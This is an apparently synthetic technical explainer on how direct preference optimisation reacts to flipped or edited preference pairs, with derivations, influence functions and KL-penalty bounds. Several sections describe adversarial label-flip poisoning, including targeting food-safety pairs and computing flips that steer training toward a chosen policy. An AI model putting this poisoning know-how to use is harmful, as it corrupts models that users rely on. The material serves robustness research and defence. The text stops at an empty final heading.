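# How direct preference optimisation responds to small changes in its preference pairs, and how far the KL penalty limits the effect

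## Direct preference optimisation and the ways its data can be changed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. DPO then raises the probability of the picked responses relative to the others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with training on a single loss of the kind used for classifiers.

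Comparisons contain mistakes, and somebody may add more on purpose. DPO has no defence of its own against either because, according to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it treats every reported preference as correct. How much does the trained model change when a few comparisons change, and how much does DPO's built-in KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, limit that change?

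### Policies, pairs and preferences

A policy, written π, is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. This probability is tiny for all but very short responses, so the formulas use its logarithm.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled chosen (y_w, for winner) and the other rejected (y_l, for loser). The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model against which DPO measures changes in probability. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. In the original method, the reference policy writes both responses and people label them. Many projects instead use a public dataset. For example, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on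 about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores from GPT-4 in place of human votes.

DPO needs an assumption about where the labels come from, and it borrows one from Bradley and Terry's work of the 1950s on paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a probability of one half of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.73, and with a gap of 3, 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A vote for the lower-reward response need not be an error, since at a gap of 1 the model predicts an average of 27 such votes in every 100. The model does rule out circular preferences (A over B, B over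 C, C over A), which real annotators can have.

The last ingredient is a distance between policies. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ. KL(p ‖ q) is an average over responses drawn from p, the distribution written first, and this matters a good deal for DPO.

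### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already had. Choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the expectation runs over responses y that π itself writes. The policy earns reward and pays for distance from the reference, at a price of β per unit. Rafailov and colleagues give the penalty two jobs in RLHF: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

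This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over π, so they merge into one:

−β · E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The lower half of the fraction looks like a policy except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that and gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective is now β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when π = π*.

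The solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1. The better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward as β goes to zero, and that the solution returns to the reference policy as β grows without limit.

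Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of two policies and nothing else. Put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*, ask it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

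L = −log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

Each logarithm is a log-ratio, the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. β times the log-ratio acts as a reward for the response, called the implicit reward. The quantity inside σ is the margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant per prompt that affects neither the labels nor the best policy.

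β now sits in front of the log-ratios, and its effect there is easy to read backwards. To predict a label with probability 0.73 the policy needs a margin of 1. With β = 1 the two log-ratios must then differ by 1, whereas with β = 0.1 they must differ by 10. A small β therefore demands a large movement away from the reference in order to express the same preference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

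### Where the penalty went

The loss has no KL term. For each preference pair, the code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss from β and four log-probabilities, those of the dataset's two responses under the trained policy and under the reference. The model generates no text during training.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluating a true KL penalty takes fresh samples from the current policy, because KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over that policy's responses. RLHF draws these samples, but DPO does not. Writers on DPO usually call its KL constraint "implicit". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering through the reference model, and *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) refers to implicit KL regularisation with strength β. This is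 a fair description of where the loss came from, but it overstates what training computes.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) is more exact about what does get computed. Its method is to expand the loss around the point where the trained policy equals the reference. For DPO, with margin m, the expansion begins

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

The middle term of the expansion rewards a larger margin, and the last term pulls the margin back towards zero. The last term therefore acts as a regulariser, but it is a squared penalty on only the pairs in the dataset, whereas a KL divergence covers all responses. The expansion also holds only near the reference policy. The derivation shows that DPO and the penalised objective have the same solution under ideal conditions, but their solutions can differ on finite data.

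### Four ways to change the data

Here is an invented pair, followed by what becomes of it.

| Change | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? | About a week. | About two months. |
| Label flip (random or adversarial) | How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? | About two months. | About a week. |
| Response edit | How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? | About a week, if you leave them in their shells. | About two months. |
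| Added pair | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | About a month. | A few days. |
| Removed pair | (none) | (none) | (none) |

A label flip swaps the two labels in a pair and leaves both texts unchanged, which reverses the sign of the margin in the loss. Random and adversarial flips share a row because they differ in how the flipped pairs were selected, which can't be determined from a single pair.

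In the model of Chowdhury and colleagues, random flips reverse each label independently with the same probability ε, the flip rate, which lies between 0 and one half. At one half, the labels would carry no information. Experimenters imitate this by swapping the two responses in the training data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) swaps them with a preset probability and uses the same set of swaps for every method it compares, so that no method gets easier data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) calls these flips pairwise noise and uses probabilities from 10% to 40%. These rates cover only the added errors, and the original labels may already contain others.

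Real labelling errors are more varied than random flips. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* separates reversed comparisons, where the annotator preferred the worse response, from ties, where the interface forced an arbitrary choice, and from noisy comparisons, where the label matches the true preference only with some probability below one. Random flipping is as likely to reverse an obvious pair as a close one, while a human annotator would probably make more mistakes on close pairs. Flipping a tied pair does no harm on average, because its label was already random.

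An adversary can choose which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) give the attacker a budget K, which allows them to swap the labels on any K or fewer pairs but change nothing else. One kind of attacker flips the pairs whose reversal would affect training most. A targeted attacker instead flips pairs to steer training towards a particular policy. Someone who wanted a model to give bad food advice would flip the egg pair and its neighbours and leave the pairs about grammar alone. The attack is dangerous because the flips can be concentrated in this way. If 10% of labels were flipped at random, the correct labels about food would normally outnumber the wrong ones by about nine to one, but an attacker with the same total number of flips can use them all on food. The attack also takes little effort, since nobody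 has to write new responses.

A response edit changes the text of one response and keeps the label. The edit may be a typo, a longer phrasing or a cut-off ending. The new text has its own probabilities under the trained policy and the reference, so one of the two log-ratios in the margin changes, rather than just the margin's sign. The edited answer in the table is still the better one, but an edit that changed "a week" to "a year" would make the label wrong.

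Adding or removing pairs changes which comparisons the dataset contains. An attacker can add poisoned pairs, such as the rice pair above. Removal tends to be a defence. One defence that Yang and colleagues propose drops the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to identify which pairs an attacker changed. Flipping a pair is equivalent to removing it and adding the same pair with the preference reversed, so for two fixed responses, removing a correct preference does less harm than flipping it.

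Flipping preference labels also alters the reference policy if the flips happen before that policy is trained on the chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues train it this way when no fine-tuned model is available, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* does the same for HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A comparison between clean and perturbed training isolates the effect on DPO only if both runs use the same reference policy.

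### Drift and policy shift

Drift is the KL divergence of a trained policy from the reference policy. Policy shift is the distance, often also a KL divergence, between the policy trained on clean data and the policy trained on perturbed data. Confusing the two leads to false reassurance, because the RLHF objective penalises drift, while anyone worried about bad labels mostly wants to know about policy shift.

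In a toy case, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The dataset holds 100 comparisons of A with B, and A wins 95 of them. With β = 1 and nothing limiting the policy, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy matches the vote share and gives A a probability of 0.95. Flipping one of A's votes to B lowers that probability to 0.94.

The drift of the clean policy is 0.95·log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05·log(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49 (in natural logarithms). This is large, because no policy on two responses can drift further than 0.69 from an even reference. The perturbed policy has a drift of 0.47. The policy shift between the two is about 0.001, whichever comes first in the formula, so the flipped label hardly changed the trained policy.

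The policy shift can also be larger than either policy's drift from the reference. If A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons and 20 of its votes are flipped, the clean policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and the perturbed policy gives it 0.4. Each policy has a drift of only 0.02, but they are on opposite sides of the reference, so the policy shift is 0.08, four times as large, and the favoured answer changes.

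### What experiments measure

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Measuring it takes little compute, because the model only has to score existing text. But it depends only on the sign of the margin between the two rewards, not the size, and any errors in the held-out labels affect it. Liu and colleagues also discuss how the implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.08, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.04. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, but the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected response.

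Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, often GPT-4, prefers the policy's answer to a baseline answer. It depends on the baseline, on how the experimenter samples the answers, and on the judge's biases. Rafailov and colleagues had to reword their instructions to GPT-4 because, under the simpler wording, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, has a version that corrects for length bias. Win rate is also poor at detecting narrow damage. If an attack spoils only the answers about food storage, the win rate on a general benchmark with two or three such prompts will barely change.

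KL divergence can measure either drift or policy shift, depending on which policies are compared. For drift, Rafailov and colleagues computed the KL from the reference on test prompts, summed over the tokens (word pieces) of each response. For policy shift, Yang and colleagues use a candidate-set KL. They give each prompt a fixed list of 100 responses, rescale each policy's probabilities to sum to one over the list, and compute the divergence between the clean policy and the one under test. Using a list makes the sum feasible, but it leaves out every other response the model might write. Of the 100 candidates, 98 come at random from the pool of training responses, so most of them answer some other prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that this KL does not directly measure the quality of responses. A policy could be far from the clean one and still be better, particularly if the "clean" labels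 had errors.

The true reward would be the ideal measure, but it is available only where researchers have built it in. Rafailov and colleagues had it for film reviews because a sentiment classifier generated the labels, so they could use the same classifier to score the results. In proofs, the true reward is assumed, and Chowdhury and colleagues state their guarantee as a gap in expected reward between the learned policy and the best one.

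## How one altered preference changes what is learned

### The best margin with unlimited data

The effect of a changed label is easiest to calculate in an ideal case, with unlimited votes on every pair and a policy that can give any response any probability. Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let q be the share of votes for A. If m is the margin of A over B, the average DPO loss on this pair is

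−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m).

The slope of this loss in m is σ(m) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = q, which means that m = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of a vote for A. Since the margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, the best difference is

log(q/(1 − q)) / β.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives the same optimum for clean and noisy preference labels, so a wrong label moves the optimum as much as a right one.

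The derivative of the optimum with respect to q is 1 / (β · q(1 − q)), which is 4/β at an even split, about 11/β at q = 0.9 and about 101/β at q = 0.99. The optimum is most sensitive when preferences are nearly unanimous, because the share of votes, q, cannot exceed one, while its log-odds can grow without limit. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

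The steepness comes from the log-odds function that DPO implicitly applies to the probability of winning a comparison. Azar and colleagues studied objectives in which a policy maximises an increasing function of that probability, minus a KL penalty. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) recounts, they showed that DPO has the same optimum as the objective that uses the log-odds, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds. A function that stayed finite at a probability of one would not reward the last few votes before unanimity so heavily.

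When every vote goes to A, no finite margin is best. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) raises this as a problem for mathematics, where one answer is plainly right and the other wrong. The optimum then gives the wrong answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so each pair looks unanimous on its own, and flipping its label would move its best margin from plus infinity to minus infinity. Real training doesn't go that far, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the pairs share the model's parameters, which makes each margin depend on many labels. For a real model, q is best read as the share of votes across many similar comparisons.

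### Strong preferences and comparisons outside the data

A change in one preference also affects other pairs, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use this to study a model's preference between A and C when its data contain no comparison of the two.

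In their example, 99% of votes prefer A to B and only 2% prefer B to C. The log-odds are about 4.6 and −3.9, so the verdict on A and C depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose one trained model learns a probability of 0.9999 for A over B and another learns 0.9801, each about 1% away from the data. The first model then gives A over C a probability of 0.995, and the second gives it 0.50. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first model, but their own formula gives 0.995.)

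This extreme sensitivity occurs only when two strong preferences pull in opposite directions. Xu and Kankanhalli give a formula for how common it is across all possible combinations of the two known probabilities. By this formula, the third probability changes more than twice as fast as one of the known ones in about 7% of combinations, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. Real preferences are not spread evenly over these combinations. A dataset of right and wrong answers, for example, would have many pairs with probabilities near 0 or 1.

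Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the idea on DPO itself, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and artificial questions about dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no sample compared the first with the third. They then put each comparison to the trained models 200 times. The models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data, but some swings occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation may be responsible. Another, simpler cause may be that the test counted the model's answers, and a DPO policy with β below 1 exaggerates even slight preferences in what it writes.

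### Random flips and targeted flips

Let η be the share of votes for A before any flips. If each label flips independently with probability ε, the new share is

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). As long as ε is below one half, symmetric flips move the share towards an even split but never reverse the preference.

When A is preferred 99% of the time (η = 0.99) and 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), A's share of the labels falls to 89.2% and its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.11. DPO divides the log-odds by β to get the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so with β = 0.1 that difference falls from 46 to 21. Flips also limit how strong a preference DPO can learn. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves that even when A is certain to be the better response, DPO's optimal probability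 for A over B is only one minus the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, the log-odds can't exceed 2.2. Preferences of 99% and 99.99%, which had log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2, end up almost equal at 2.1 and 2.2.

The effect on the model's output can be quite different from the effect on the log-ratios. The table shows the ideal policy's probability of A when A and B are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5.

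| Votes for A | Change to the labels | New share | Log-odds | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% flipped at random | 0.892 | 4.60 → 2.11 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 10% flipped at random | 0.54 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.88 → 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 10 votes in 100 moved from A to B | 0.45 | 0.20 → −0.20 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.88 → 0.12 |

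The strong preference loses more than half of its log-odds, but with β = 0.1 the policy still writes A almost every time. The near-tie's log-odds barely change, but dividing by β makes that change ten times larger in the policy. Ten well-chosen flips in a hundred pairs are then enough to turn a model that usually writes A into one that usually writes B. With β = 1, the same flips only move the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.45.

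Flipped labels can matter even for the strong preference if the reference policy favours B. Suppose the reference policy gives A a log-probability 30 lower than B's, which can easily happen when A is much longer. With β = 0.1 and clean labels, DPO raises A's log-probability relative to B's by 46, and A ends up millions of times as likely as B. With 10% of the labels flipped, the increase is only 21, and A stays thousands of times less likely than B. Preference accuracy would not fall, because the implicit reward still ranks A first.

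Flips can reverse the majority preference when they affect one side's votes more than the other's. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* allows votes for A and votes for B to have different flip rates, ε₀ and ε₁. If η is A's share of the votes before flipping, its share afterwards is q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η). If 60% of votes favour A, and 30% of those flip while no vote for B does, A's share drops to 42% and B becomes the majority choice. An attacker who chooses the labels can create this imbalance, but so can honest annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

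Even symmetric flips leave data that the Bradley-Terry model generally cannot fit exactly. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9. The model then requires A to beat C with probability 0.988. After 10% random flips, the shares are 0.82 for A over B, 0.82 for B over C and 0.89 for A over C. The first two now imply 0.95 for the third, so no set of rewards reproduces all three. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise is 0.78, 0.78 and 0.93, which makes A's lead over B smaller, and its lead over C larger, than in the flipped data. This mismatch remains even with unlimited data and a policy that can take any form. The compromise also depends on how often each comparison occurs. The formula for a single pair's optimum is exact only when the pair stands alone or the noisy shares are consistent with the model.

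### What a flipped pair does during training

The optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion. How a flipped pair acts along the way depends on the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. For one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues give it as

−β · σ(−m) · Δ, where Δ = ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x).

Here m is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, and therefore along Δ, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1, small for pairs that the model already ranks as labelled and close to 1 for pairs that it ranks firmly the other way.

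Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether its label is right or wrong. The weights separate as the model learns. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Flipping its label without changing the model would make the margin −3 and the weight 0.95, about 20 times as large. In general, flipping the label of a correctly labelled pair with margin m multiplies its weight by e^m, so the proportional increase is largest where the model most strongly favours the correct response.

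Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* likewise treats the emphasis on mismatched pairs as helpful for learning from comparisons. However, *ROPO* (2024) points out that when the implicit reward disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, and the weighting then amplifies the noise. These claims can all be true, because a hard but correct pair and a flipped pair both have a negative margin.

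A single label gives limited evidence of whether it was flipped, especially when the two responses are close in quality. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from a single annotation is 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true margin d is known. This is also the share of unflipped votes that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for the worse response, and it falls to 1% only at a margin of 4.6. *ROPO* similarly shows that, as a pair approaches an even split or the flip rate rises, the policy must be closer to its optimum before the DPO loss can separate clean labels from noisy ones.

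Averaging over the votes on one pair shows where the optimum margin lies. A share q of the votes pushes A's margin up with weight σ(−m), and the rest push it down with weight σ(m), so the net push is β(q − σ(m)). At the start this is β(q − ½), which has the right sign whenever most votes are correct. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that the updates go the right way on average when the flip rate is below one half. But the push weakens as the margin grows and reaches zero at m = log(q/(1 − q)). If A is always better and 10% of its labels are flipped, the flipped labels supply a tenth of the total weight at the start and half of it at the optimum. Stopping early can therefore reduce the harm from wrong labels, but the model also learns less from the correct ones.

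The weight of a flipped pair never exceeds 1, but even an extreme mislabel still affects training. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that DPO is not redescending, meaning that the influence of an observation does not return to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. As a flipped label becomes less probable under the model, its influence approaches a constant above zero. A redescending loss would ignore the least probable labels, including correct labels on pairs that the model had got badly wrong.

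### The constant shift from a label flip

The change that a flip makes to the gradient has a much simpler form than the gradient itself. Flipping the label changes the margin from m to −m and reverses Δ, so the pair's gradient goes from −β · σ(−m) · Δ to +β · σ(m) · Δ. The difference is

β · (σ(m) + σ(−m)) · Δ = β · Δ,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always sum to one. The margin has dropped out. At any given parameters, the total change in the gradient doesn't depend on whether the model agreed with the original label.

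The result is stronger for a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed numerical features ψ(x, y) of each prompt and response, apart from a normalising term. That term is the same for both responses and cancels, leaving Δ = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l), which does not depend on the policy's parameters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and build their attack on it. Each possible flip contributes a known, fixed vector to the gradient throughout training, and the contributions of several flips add. An attacker with a target policy can therefore calculate the total needed and search for a set of flips that comes close to it, without retraining the model for every candidate set.

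For other differentiable policies, including neural networks, the identity still holds exactly at each point, but Δ changes with the parameters. An attacker's list of the most harmful flips, computed at the start of training, may therefore be out of date by the end. Yang and colleagues also note that deciding whether any suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

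Yang and colleagues also observe that a smaller β weakens the effect of each flip, since the shift in the gradient is proportional to β. The ideal case seemed to show the opposite, with sensitivity proportional to 1/β. Reconciling the two requires knowing how far the trained parameters move for a given shift in the gradient.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates that movement without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The idea is to give one training example slightly more weight, find the rate at which the best parameters change, and extend that rate in a straight line. Replacing one example out of n changes the parameters by approximately

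−(1/n) · H⁻¹ · (new gradient − old gradient).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits how far the parameters move. The same formula covers a label flip and an edited response, because it uses only the gradients before and after the change. For a flip, the gradients differ by β · Δ, so the parameters move by about −(β/n) · H⁻¹ · Δ.

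With a log-linear policy, DPO is a logistic regression on differences between features, and H is the average of β² · σ(m) · σ(−m) · ΔΔᵀ over all pairs. For two responses and n votes, H reduces to β² · q(1 − q), and one flip changes the difference between the log-ratios by about 1/(n · β · q(1 − q)). This is the sensitivity of the ideal case multiplied by 1/n, the fraction of votes that changed.

The shift in the gradient is thus proportional to β and the resistance to β², so the resulting shift in the parameters is proportional to 1/β. Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the squared distance between the parameters and those of the reference model, which adds λ to the resistance. In one dimension, with h for the average of σ(m) · σ(−m) · Δ² and λ scaled to the average loss, a flip moves the parameter by about β/(n(β²h + λ)). A smaller β therefore weakens the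 effect of the flip when λ is much larger than β²h, but strengthens it when λ is much smaller. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so the ideal case's 1/β scaling is the better guide to where full training would end.

The Hessian also explains how DPO's influence can be bounded in the sense of Fujisawa and colleagues while its sensitivity near unanimity is unlimited. Their comparison concerns the part of the influence that depends on the flipped pair, which has a weight of at most 1. But pairs with large margins contribute little to H, since their σ(m) · σ(−m) is close to zero. When all the other votes agree and the model has fitted them well, H therefore does almost nothing to limit the effect of one dissenting vote.

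These are first-order estimates, and they are least accurate where the sensitivity is highest. If A wins 95 of 100 votes and β is 1, the formula predicts that flipping one of A's votes will change the log-odds by 0.21, and the exact change is 0.19. If A wins 99 votes, the formula predicts 1.01 and the exact change is 0.70. The theory also assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, and were still useful for a small neural network that violated the assumptions, but a language model violates them much more.

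Calculating the Hessian of a language model also takes a lot of compute, so *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the identity matrix, a common shortcut. A pair's score is then β · σ(−m) times the inner product of its Δ with the average direction that would improve the model on a set of held-out pairs. A high score means that training on the pair should help with the held-out ones.

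Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each epoch they sorted the pairs into three equal groups by score and continued DPO on each group separately. Training on the low-scoring pairs raised the loss on 300 test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. The high-scoring pairs, which in theory should have been the best, lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. They interpreted this as overfitting, with a few margins becoming very large and many others shrinking. Only the medium-scoring pairs steadily improved both the loss and the margin. The truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs from the middle of the ranking.

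They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another, which fits the formula, since m and Δ both depend on the current policy. Computing the influence scores took almost ten hours for Llama-3.2-1B, while a substitute based on the loss and the margin took five minutes. Training on the 50–64% of the data selected with the substitute raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all of it. That is a good result for data selection, but it tests the substitute rather than the influence scores.

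Leaving out the Hessian may matter most for harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared influence scores with and without it on a reward model, which uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores without the Hessian were about as good as chance at finding the most harmful pairs, but better than the scores with it at finding the most helpful ones. Dropping the 10% of pairs ranked worst by the scores with the Hessian raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

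A pair's current score is also a poor guide to the effect of flipping it. The flip reverses the sign of Δ and changes the weight from σ(−m) to σ(m), so the new score is −e^m times the old one. A correct pair with a margin of 3 may have a score near zero because the model has already learned it, and so would seem safe to ignore. Flipping it would make the score harmful and about 20 times as large.

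## Bounds on the shift and what the KL penalty guarantees

An influence function estimates how far a policy moves, while a bound limits how far any change of a given size can move it. The KL penalty provides such a bound, but only when the size of the change in the reward is known.

### When the reward changes by a limited amount

The penalised objective has the exact solution π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Suppose that the reward of every response changes by at most δ, from r to r′, while β and the reference policy stay the same. The log-probability of a response then changes by

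(r′ − r)/β − log(Z′/Z).

The first term is at most δ/β in size. The second has the same bound, because the change multiplies every term in the sum Z by a factor between exp(−δ/β) and exp(δ/β). So no log-probability can change by more than 2δ/β.

The KL divergence has its own limit. Let d = r′ − r. Averaging over the responses of the old policy π gives

KL(π ‖ π′) = log E[exp(d/β)] − E[d/β].

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, applies to any random quantity X that stays within an interval of width w. For such a quantity, log E[exp(X)] − E[X] is at most w²/8. Here X is d/β, which lies between −δ/β and δ/β, so the width is 2δ/β and

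KL(π ‖ π′) ≤ δ²/(2β²).

This limit is derived here from the exact solution, not quoted from a paper. The same argument gives the same limit for KL(π′ ‖ π).

With δ = 0.1, the policy shifts by at most 0.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at β = 0.5 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This fivefold increase in β makes the KL limit 25 times smaller, but the limit on the change in any response's log-probability only five times smaller, from 2 to 0.4. The probability of a single response can therefore change by a factor of up to 7.4 at β = 0.1 and up to 1.5 at β = 0.5.

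The bound is the same for any reference policy. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt has no effect, so the bound depends on how much the reward changes differ between responses. If the changes span a range of width w, the bound is w²/(8β²). When only one response's reward changes, by 0.1, the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.125 nats instead of 0.5. The actual shift is even smaller if the policy rarely writes that response. If its probability is 0.01, raising its reward by 0.1 produces a shift of about 0.007 nats. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines the sensitivity of a policy as the rate at which its probabilities change with the reward. From the exact solution, a response with probability π has a rate of π(1 − π)/β with respect to its own reward, which is close to zero when π is near 0 or 1.

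The bound's tightness varies across the earlier two-response cases. When ten votes in a hundred move from A to B and A's share falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the reward gap changes by 0.40. At β = 1 the bound and the exact policy shift are both 0.020, and at β = 0.1 the bound is 2.0 and the exact shift is 1.5. The bound is much looser when 10% random flips reduce a 99% preference. At β = 1 it is 0.77 and the exact shift is 0.08, because the clean policy puts almost all its probability on one response. The limit of 2δ/β on log-probability differences also applies to the KL divergence, since an average of these differences can't exceed the largest one. It is the tighter of the two bounds when δ is more than 4β.

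All this requires the change in reward to be bounded over every response the model could write. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* ensures this by assuming that the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and a maximum, R_max. Because the reference policy is the solution for a constant reward, the same assumption limits drift from that policy to at most R_max²/(8β²), which is 0.5 nats when R_max = 1 and β = 0.5. DPO does not limit its implicit reward in this way.

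A limit on drift alone gives a much weaker guarantee about policy shift. Pinsker's inequality implies that if two policies each have a drift of at most D, the probabilities they give to any set of responses differ by at most √(2D). In the earlier case where A's share of the votes fell from 60% to 40%, each policy had a drift of 0.02, so the limit is 0.2, equal to the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. But at a drift of 0.5 nats the limit reaches 1, which any two policies satisfy. That is a very small drift for a whole response, only 0.005 nats per token over 100 tokens.

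### From flipped labels to a policy shift

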